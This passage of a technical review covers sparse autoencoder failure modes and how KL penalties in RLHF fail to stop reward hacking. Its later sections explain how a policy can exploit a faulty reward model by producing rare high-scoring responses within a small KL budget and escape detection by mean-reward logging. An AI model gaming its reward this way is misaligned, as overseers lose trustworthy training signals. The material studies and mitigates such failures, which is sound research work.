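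By itself, though, the new term is lowest in this batch, at about 7.07, when the child's latent takes over a third of the parent, so it does not favor complete separation. Jin and colleagues give the general condition under which more absorption raises the penalty, and it held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. Their full penalty also multiplies each pair's total by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. This factor is 0.5 for the merged latents in the example and 0 for the separate ones, so the full penalty favors separation here. But it also penalizes any two latents with similar directions, even if the model uses similar directions for two distinct concepts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress such latents.

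In five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, the penalty lowered the average absorption score from 0.191 to 0.066. Reconstruction did not get worse, as measured by how well the model's predictions hold up when the reconstruction replaces the original activations (0.962 before, 0.963 after). In a single comparison on Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.041. A larger penalty coefficient reduced absorption further but began to harm the predictions. The benchmark measures absorption only on the first letters of words, so the results are weaker evidence about concepts that are harder to label.

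### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the reconstruction term instead. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents and reconstructs the input several times, first with a small group from the start of the order, then with larger groups that each include the previous one, up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions. The first groups have to represent general concepts to reconstruct the input accurately, while later latents can add detail.

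Suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent from the earlier example. When the child is also present, this group cannot represent it, so the squared error is 1. If absorption has also made the parent's latent inactive, the error is 2. The child is present in 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the average error while reducing L1 by about 0.03. Absorption therefore improves the objective only if the L1 coefficient is above about 1.7, whereas in a standard autoencoder any positive coefficient is enough. In a synthetic test with a hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features and a standard one did not.

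The nested losses have no such effect if the parent and child latents first appear in the same group, because every group then contains both or neither. When a small group has only one latent for both features, that latent's best direction is tilted about 13 degrees from the parent toward the child, since this captures some of both. The full dictionary reconstructs better with less tilt, but minimizing the sum of the losses still requires a compromise between the small group's loss and the full dictionary's.

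In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders performed best on absorption and on several measures of whether researchers can change one concept without affecting others. They were slightly worse at reconstruction for a given L0. Their advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active, and they had no advantage on one of the measures in a much smaller language model. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, Matryoshka had the lowest absorption score (0.036) but also the lowest score for preserving the model's predictions (0.960). A designer who ranked autoencoders only by sparsity and reconstruction would have passed over the design with the least absorption.

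Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, identify redundant latents, differences between training runs and extra computation as remaining problems. They repeatedly trained a Matryoshka autoencoder, kept the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most to the language model's predictions, and reinitialized everything else before training again. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. Autoencoders built around this core improved on several benchmark measures. They select latents by their usefulness to the model, which is closer to the intended purpose than sparsity is, but a useful latent can still combine several concepts.

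### Mixing features when too few latents can be active

Some autoencoders have a fixed limit on L0, so the optimizer cannot lower the count by merging features, but it can still merge them to improve reconstruction within the limit. Suppose only one latent can be active, and half of the inputs that contain one feature also contain a second. Across all inputs that contain the first feature, a latent that points only along that feature has an average squared error of 0.5, while a latent that points halfway between the two features has an average squared error of 0.25.

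In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this with five synthetic features, of which two were present on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each took on some of its direction; when it tended not to occur with them, the amount was negative. In the same way, a latent for French poetry could acquire a negative component for Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

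A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With the limit set at 5 active features, the trained autoencoder's mean squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare designs by plotting reconstruction accuracy against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

The obvious remedy is to allow more active latents, but nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking whether latents that should be inactive on a typical input have decoder directions that still line up with it. If they do, those latents probably contain components of other features. In the synthetic test, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0 of 11. In two language models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and latents also worked best as detectors of known concepts at an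 L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

The measure does not always rise when L0 is too high, so it is only a guide, and using it requires training several autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the use. A higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, while a lower one often made individual latents easier to describe, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Raising L0 also gives a researcher more latents to read for each input, which is the work that sparsity was supposed to reduce.

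### Massive activations and the size of latents

A limit on L0 doesn't restrict how large the active latents are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this makes an autoencoder's most important latents depend on the random seed. Language models produce a few extremely large activation values, often on particular tokens such as the first in a text. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations.

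A single latent that points along this dominant direction can represent it, and so can several latents that point partly along it, if their other components cancel. For a signal of size 100, a single aligned latent needs an activation of 100, while two latents that point 60 degrees to either side need 100 each, for a total of 200. Both codes reconstruct the signal exactly and stay within a limit of 64 active latents, so TopK does not favor either. Strictly speaking, no cost has shifted, because the second code does not lower the measured cost. There are infinitely many such combinations, and each training run ends up with a different one.

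These arbitrary latents also look important. Researchers often measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and seeing how much worse the language model predicts text. If one of the two latents in the example is set to zero, the other's sideways component no longer cancels, leaving an error as large as the original signal. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second run, meaning no latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs. For 50 latents chosen at random, the figure was about 27.

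Delisle and Tan then added an L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2. With the limit still at 64, agreement between runs on the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. In the example, the L1 penalty is 200 for the two-latent code and 100 for the aligned latent, so training now favors the aligned latent. Autoencoders that used ordinary L1 penalties instead of TopK already agreed on 95% to 100% of their top latents in every model tested. L1 causes shrinkage and encourages absorption, but it helps here because it penalizes the size of activations.

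The example does not fully explain the improvement. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, but it should have dropped if the penalty simply replaced combinations with one aligned latent. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, though different runs now found many of the same ones. The penalty made the results reproducible, but a latent that appears in two runs can still combine several concepts.

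A more direct repair removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterward. In the affected models, this raised agreement on the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding latents partly aligned with that direction from an existing autoencoder's importance ranking achieved similar agreement without retraining. Neither repair makes the whole dictionary much more reproducible. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a counterpart in another run.

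### What the reconstruction error leaves out

The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the percentage of variance explained. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of the variance lay along the dominant direction, which was easy to reconstruct. Everything else made up only about 0.11% of the variance, and the autoencoders left 33% of that unexplained. This loss was only about 0.04% of the total variance, so it barely appeared in the overall figure.

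Among publicly released autoencoders, the size of this effect depends mostly on how developers prepare the activations. For one family trained on Qwen models, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the reported error. When Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes, as the developers had done in training, the two errors were nearly equal. In Delisle and Tan's own Qwen autoencoders, removing the dominant direction cut the error in the remaining directions by about a third but still left more than a fifth of the variance in those directions unexplained.

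The training objective penalizes the error only by its size. A sparsity penalty can therefore push a weak latent to zero, as in the earlier shrinkage example, even if the feature it represents strongly affects the model's behavior. The code becomes sparser, but the feature is now part of the error and no latent represents it.

Experiments with autoencoders can also conceal how much the latents leave out. In their first-letter tests, Chanin and colleagues added the reconstruction error back so that inserting the autoencoder would not change the model's output. This is sensible for studying individual latents, but the model then works equally well however much they omit. Researchers can measure the total damage by running the model on the reconstruction alone and checking how much worse it predicts text, but this doesn't identify the missing concepts.

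## How a policy can spend a KL budget on a few outputs

A KL penalty averages over the responses a policy produces, so the policy can concentrate very large changes in a few responses and add little to the penalty, as long as it produces those responses rarely.

### The price of a rare response

Suppose a reward model has a fault and gives one particular response a score of 1,000, while ordinary responses score about 0. The reference model produces this response with probability $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. The policy raises the probability to 0.01 and scales everything else down slightly to make room. The divergence is

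$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{e^{-50}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1 - e^{-50}} \approx 0.454 - 0.010 = 0.44 \text{ nats}$$

For responses of 500 tokens, the KL divergence is less than 0.001 nats per token, and longer responses would lower that figure further. The mean reward rises by 10. The divergence is small because the logarithm turns a probability ratio of $5 \times 10^{19}$ into about 45 nats, which count for only 1% of responses.

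A much milder change can use more of the KL budget. If the policy samples only from the better half of the reference model's responses, each at double its old probability, none of its outputs are unusual for the reference model, but the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

How often the policy uses the faulty response depends on how the designer applies the penalty. With a target of 8 nats, the figure Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy can produce it about 17% of the time and earn a mean reward of 170. With a fixed coefficient $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The faulty response makes up more than half of the output whenever $\beta$ is below 20, and nearly all of it at ordinary coefficients. A designer would notice a model that always gives the same answer, but a policy held to a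 small budget is harder to catch because its measured divergence is on target and most of its responses are normal.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the errors of a reward make this possible in general. The answer depends on the tail of the reward's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, it falls at least as fast as some exponential. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential:

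$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

Their first theorem is that if rewards under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any budget $\epsilon > 0$, another distribution has a mean reward above $M$ and a divergence below $\epsilon$. To prove it, they pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. Those rewards are all larger than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the mean. The divergence is roughly

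$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

As $t$ grows, the policy uses the extreme rewards less often, but each use adds more nats to the KL divergence because those rewards were rarer to begin with. With heavy tails, the drop in frequency outweighs the increase per use, and the total KL divergence shrinks to zero. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the mean reward by about 10 or more with three tails.

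| Probability of a reward above $t$ | $t = 1{,}000$, used 1% of the time | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, used 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ (light) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Normal (light) | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

A second theorem extends this to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text and a policy can reproduce any chosen distribution over responses token by token. If the reward is the sum of light-tailed true quality and heavy-tailed error, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but their true quality is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Measuring KL over the states a policy visits, instead of over its actions, does not prevent it.

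If rewards are light-tailed, by contrast, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean reward. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, a budget of $K$ nats can raise the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so 0.44 nats can raise it by less than one standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

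It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of quality. In one of their examples, only mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, have any error, and it is normally distributed with an average of zero at every level of quality. Selecting for very high scores then picks out mediocre responses with large errors, so quality ends up no higher than 1.

A KL budget might make quality worse. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which a policy can use its divergence for better responses, more frequent exploits or more extreme ones. Once exploits account for most of the reward, lowering quality frees up budget with little loss of reward, so they expect quality to fall back to about the reference level.

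### How likely the failure is in practice

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic reference than random text.

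They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of its KL budget to raise mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed total reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, they found no sign in these reward models of the heavy-tailed errors that the theorem assumes.

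Ordinary training might not find such a fault even if it existed. In a billion samples from the reference model, the chance of seeing a response with probability $e^{-50}$ is about 2 in $10^{13}$. To reach that response, the policy would have to move through related responses that also score well, or generalize to a response it had never tried.

If the policy did learn to produce it 1% of the time, a batch of 500 samples would contain about five copies, each with a reward of 1,000. Someone reading a few outputs could easily miss them, but checking the highest reward in each batch would catch them. Logging only the mean reward and mean divergence is therefore not enough, and logging the maximum reward as well takes little effort. The check is weaker for rarer and larger exploits. A response with a reward of 1,000,000, produced once in 100,000 samples, also adds 10 to the mean but appears in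 only one batch in 200.

If true quality is also heavy-tailed, the theorem does not determine the outcome. A policy can then reach almost any combination of quality and error with a small KL budget, and the result depends on whether the responses with extreme scores are actually good.

Bounding the reward removes the problem. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, a response produced 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the mean reward. Clipping a learned reward has a similar effect, but it can introduce its own error when the real gains or losses are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones.

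### Over-optimizing a reward model

Reward models can fail under a KL penalty without any extreme scores. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

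Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it followed $d(a - bd)$. This second curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

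A KL penalty made the gold score stop changing earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like ending training early. It did raise the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and they advised against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-$n$ for similar results, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

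If reward models are light-tailed, these results need an explanation, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because responses that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. They also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

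Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. However, in the experiments on invented details described earlier, a coefficient of 0.01 nearly eliminated a late decline in quality. A KL penalty can evidently stop a policy near its peak quality, but there is little evidence that it improves the responses before that point.

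If the penalty mostly decides when to stop, a designer needs to know how much divergence to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer for normally distributed rewards. With $M$ human comparisons, a fraction $p$ of possible responses relevant to any one prompt, and a budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

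With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, a budget above 8.7 nats does not raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would move that point by only 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold score grew about as the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not reinforcement learning. They also assumed normally distributed rewards, which excludes heavy tails.

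Other researchers have looked for a better safeguard than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the objective and reward models are more accurate. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead applies a penalty to the reward model's internal representations of responses, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

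### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between the two models' probabilities, without the logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The chi-squared divergence is 1 for the policy that samples from the better half of responses, and $0.01 \times 5 \times 10^{19}$, or about $5 \times 10^{17}$, for the policy with the faulty response. If the reward has a finite variance $\sigma^2$, the mean reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a chi-squared budget also works with heavy tails, including the power law in the table above.

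*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason to use chi-squared divergence. A reward model trained on the reference model's responses is accurate on those responses, and chi-squared divergence limits how much less accurate it can be on the policy's. In essence, if its typical error on the reference model's responses is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the policy's is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$. This bound is $1.4\varepsilon$ for the better-half policy but about $7 \times 10^8\,\varepsilon$ for the policy with the faulty response, which is too large to be useful.

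If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ can multiply a response's probability under the reference policy by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In a simplified version of their example, the reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives a bad response, worth 0, with probability 0.005, but the reward model scores it at 1 because the training data didn't include it. Everything else is worth 0 and scores 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the bad response 60% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.25. With the chi-squared term added, the best policy gives the bad response about 3% of the time and earns 0.47.

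Laidlaw and colleagues used a chi-squared term in their language-model training. The penalty for each sampled response was the ratio plus its inverse minus 2, which is about 98 for a ratio of 100. For the same ratio, their KL term is 3.6.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$ at order 2. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails, but not for power laws. In the faulty-response example, an order-2 budget of 8 nats lets the policy produce the response in fewer than one in a billion samples, while a KL budget of the same size allows it in 17% of samples.

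The guarantee applies to a budget, and subtracting the same divergence from the reward as a penalty may not work as well. A policy that always gives the faulty response has a divergence of 50 nats at every order, so with a coefficient of 1 it receives a reward of 1,000 and a penalty of only 50. A chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient would limit the response's probability to about $10^{-19}$.

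Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their order. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off. All these runs used a penalty coefficient of 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same change in the policy, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty.

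In a second experiment, the researchers trained a policy to exploit a real weakness in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can give nonsense high scores when it is fed raw token numbers. The rewards had heavier tails under KL than under Rényi penalties, and a separate quality score again rose and then fell under KL but leveled off under the alternatives. However, the experiment measured the tails of rewards under the trained policies, whereas Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns rewards under the reference model.

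### Tokens where a large change is useful

Useful learning can also be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers by writing out the steps, then used reinforcement learning to teach it slightly longer numbers. Before the reinforcement learning, the model already got most steps right on the longer numbers, but it failed at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat a longer number as if it had the old length. A mistake there almost always made the final answer wrong, and the original model was much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

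A KL penalty is largest at these critical tokens. If the reference model gives the right digit a probability of 5% and the policy raises it to 95%, the divergence at that token is 2.65 nats, while hundreds of correctly copied digits add nothing to the penalty. In Vassoyan and colleagues' experiments with a standard penalty, the policy often returned to its original probabilities at critical tokens.

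They therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of the reference model's certainty,

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. In a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits, certainty at critical tokens was about 0.13 lower than elsewhere. If it is 1 elsewhere and 0.87 at a critical token, an exponent of 10 cuts the penalty there to about a quarter. On eight-digit addition, this version clearly outperformed the standard penalty, and the policy kept its improvements at critical tokens. The test covered one small model on one task, and the weighting gives no help where the reference model is confidently wrong.

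Researchers have tried similar schemes on larger reasoning models. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) applies a stronger KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, which it treats as factual knowledge, and a weaker one to high-entropy tokens, where the reasoning could continue in several ways. In its experiments, training collapsed without a KL penalty, and a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered final performance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also targets low-entropy tokens, but does so to keep the policy's outputs varied, and it penalizes changes more heavily at the tokens that most affect entropy.

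*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets the KL penalty by a token's role instead of its entropy. Tokens essential to the reasoning always keep the full penalty, while redundant ones lose it once the response exceeds its length limit. A separate term then discourages the redundant tokens in proportion to the share of the response that is over the limit.

The two kinds of repricing address different problems. The table compares the three divergences on the changes discussed so far.

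| Change | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only from the better half of responses | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Raise the right digit from 5% to 95% | 2.65 | 2.89 | 17 |
| Raise the faulty response from $e^{-50}$ to 1% | 0.44 | 41 | $5 \times 10^{17}$ |

The KL penalty is six times as large for the useful correction as for the exploit. Chi-squared and Rényi divergence both penalize the exploit more, and Rényi divergence does so while barely increasing the penalty on the correction. But neither depends on whether a rare response is good or bad. If the reference model finds the correct proof of a theorem once in a million attempts, raising this rate to 50% produces a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

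Weights based on the reference model's certainty lower the penalty on the correction but do not raise it on the exploit. They can even lower the exploit's penalty if the policy can reach the faulty response by choosing very unlikely tokens at points where the reference model is uncertain. KL is still the usual regularizer. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that many others have appeared in the literature and disappeared by the next generation of models.

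## What a KL penalty is computed on: actions, outcomes and reasoning text

After choosing a divergence, a designer must decide what to compute it on. The penalty can compare the actions that the policy and the reference model take, the situations they end up in, or the tokens they generate in one part of a response. Each choice leaves different changes unpenalized. The code that applies the penalty also matters, because training follows the penalty's gradient, and an accurate estimate of a divergence can have the wrong gradient.

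### Actions and outcomes

The usual KL penalty compares action distributions. In each state the policy visits, it measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next action differ from the reference model's, and then it averages over states. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

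$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The values of $\mu_\pi$ add up to one, and the policy's average reward is the expected reward under this distribution.

In the diabetes simulator described earlier, the policy was only somewhat more likely than the reference to give slightly less insulin. But glucose carries over from one step to the next, so small differences in dosing accumulated and produced the unhealthy glucose levels. The divergence between the action distributions stayed low even though the occupancy measures came to differ greatly.

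For example, suppose a patient starts out healthy, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of choosing an action that makes the patient permanently unwell. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the patient is healthy for about 50% of the discounted time. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, that falls to 34%. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is 0.004 nats while the patient is healthy and zero afterward, so it averages 0.0013 nats over the new policy's discounted time. The divergence between the two policies' shares of time healthy and unwell is 0.057 nats, more than 40 times as large.

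Smaller steps widen the gap. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and $\gamma = 0.999$, the shares of time are almost the same as before, but the average action divergence is only 0.00013 nats. The policy is penalized once for the unusual action but collects reward for the state that follows at every later step.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that action penalties cannot give a general guarantee. Their theorem covers every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of one. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared therefore gives no guarantee if the penalty still compares actions. The environment is constructed after the penalty is fixed, so an action penalty may still work in a particular case.

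### A bound for occupancy penalties

Comparing occupancy measures does allow a guarantee. It depends on the researchers' definition of reward hacking, in which the reference policy is called the base policy. A proxy reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

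In their traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is a short average commute. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. A policy optimized for average speed stops a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, so highway traffic never slows down for merging cars, but the cars behind the stopped car never arrive. A policy that improves the commute only a little is not hacking under this definition, because it does better than the base policy.

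Let $G$ be a policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\geq\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus $r$ times the true reward then has variance $1 - r^2$. Moving to a new occupancy measure can raise the average of this difference by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

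With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the deduction is 0.6. If the proxy rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the deduction is 1.2, and the true reward could fall. The bound suggests training on the proxy minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The coefficient is $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so it shrinks as the proxy's correlation with the true reward increases.

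In practice, the designer rarely knows $r$, because computing it requires the true reward. The bound also applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, and it may guarantee no improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy does better than the base policy on both rewards, but the right-hand side of the bound is never above zero. The penalized objective then gives no reason to leave the base policy, which prevents both reward hacking and improvement.

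### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where optimizing the proxy without a penalty leads to reward hacking. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulators, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits some political costs of restrictions, and a gridworld in which a robot gets proxy reward for watering tomatoes but also for standing in a spot where all the tomatoes look watered. In the fifth, they trained a chat model with 1.4 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward.

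The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The occupancy penalties here compare states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
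| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Proxy, occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In the glucose task, action penalties prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The best result from 14 action KL coefficients, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, was −73.4. Occupancy KL reached −48.9, most of the way to the result of training on the true reward, and switching to chi-squared added only a little more. In this task, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy mattered much more than the choice of divergence. In the gridworld, though, switching from KL to chi-squared raised the score from 6.86 to 9.17 with an occupancy penalty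 but made almost no difference with an action penalty.

Occupancy penalties were less successful elsewhere. In the pandemic simulator, every penalized policy scored far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. Penalties on states alone improved the best pandemic result to −10.24, but in traffic a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either action penalty.

These results also depend on a well-chosen coefficient, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer usually cannot do that. In traffic, halving the best coefficient for occupancy chi-squared hardly changed the median but made results vary enormously between runs. At a quarter of the best coefficient, the median fell to −54.

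Sometimes no KL coefficient ranks the good policy first. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one that hacks the observed reward, and a good one trained on the true reward. It tests whether any coefficient ranks the good policy above the other two. Suppose the good policy raises the observed reward by 1 at a divergence of 2 from the safe policy, while the hacking policy raises it by 3 at a divergence of 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if the coefficient is below 0.5 and beats the hacking one only if it is above 1, so no coefficient does both. If the hacking policy's divergence were 10, any coefficient between 0.25 and 0.5 would rank the good policy first.

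With one method of deriving policies from the trained networks, a suitable coefficient for the square root of chi-squared existed for all ten random seeds in one setting and for none in the other three. With a second method, one existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds across the four settings. The test ranks only three fixed policies, so training with the penalty might still find a good policy between them. But an occupancy penalty cannot distinguish a hack from an improvement if both take the policy equally far from its usual states.

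### Single-turn chat and agents

For single-turn chat, action and occupancy penalties are the same. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one response, and the episode ends. The policy does not influence the prompts, so the ratio between the two occupancy measures equals the ratio between the response probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergences are also equal if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They therefore tested only action penalties in the chat experiment.

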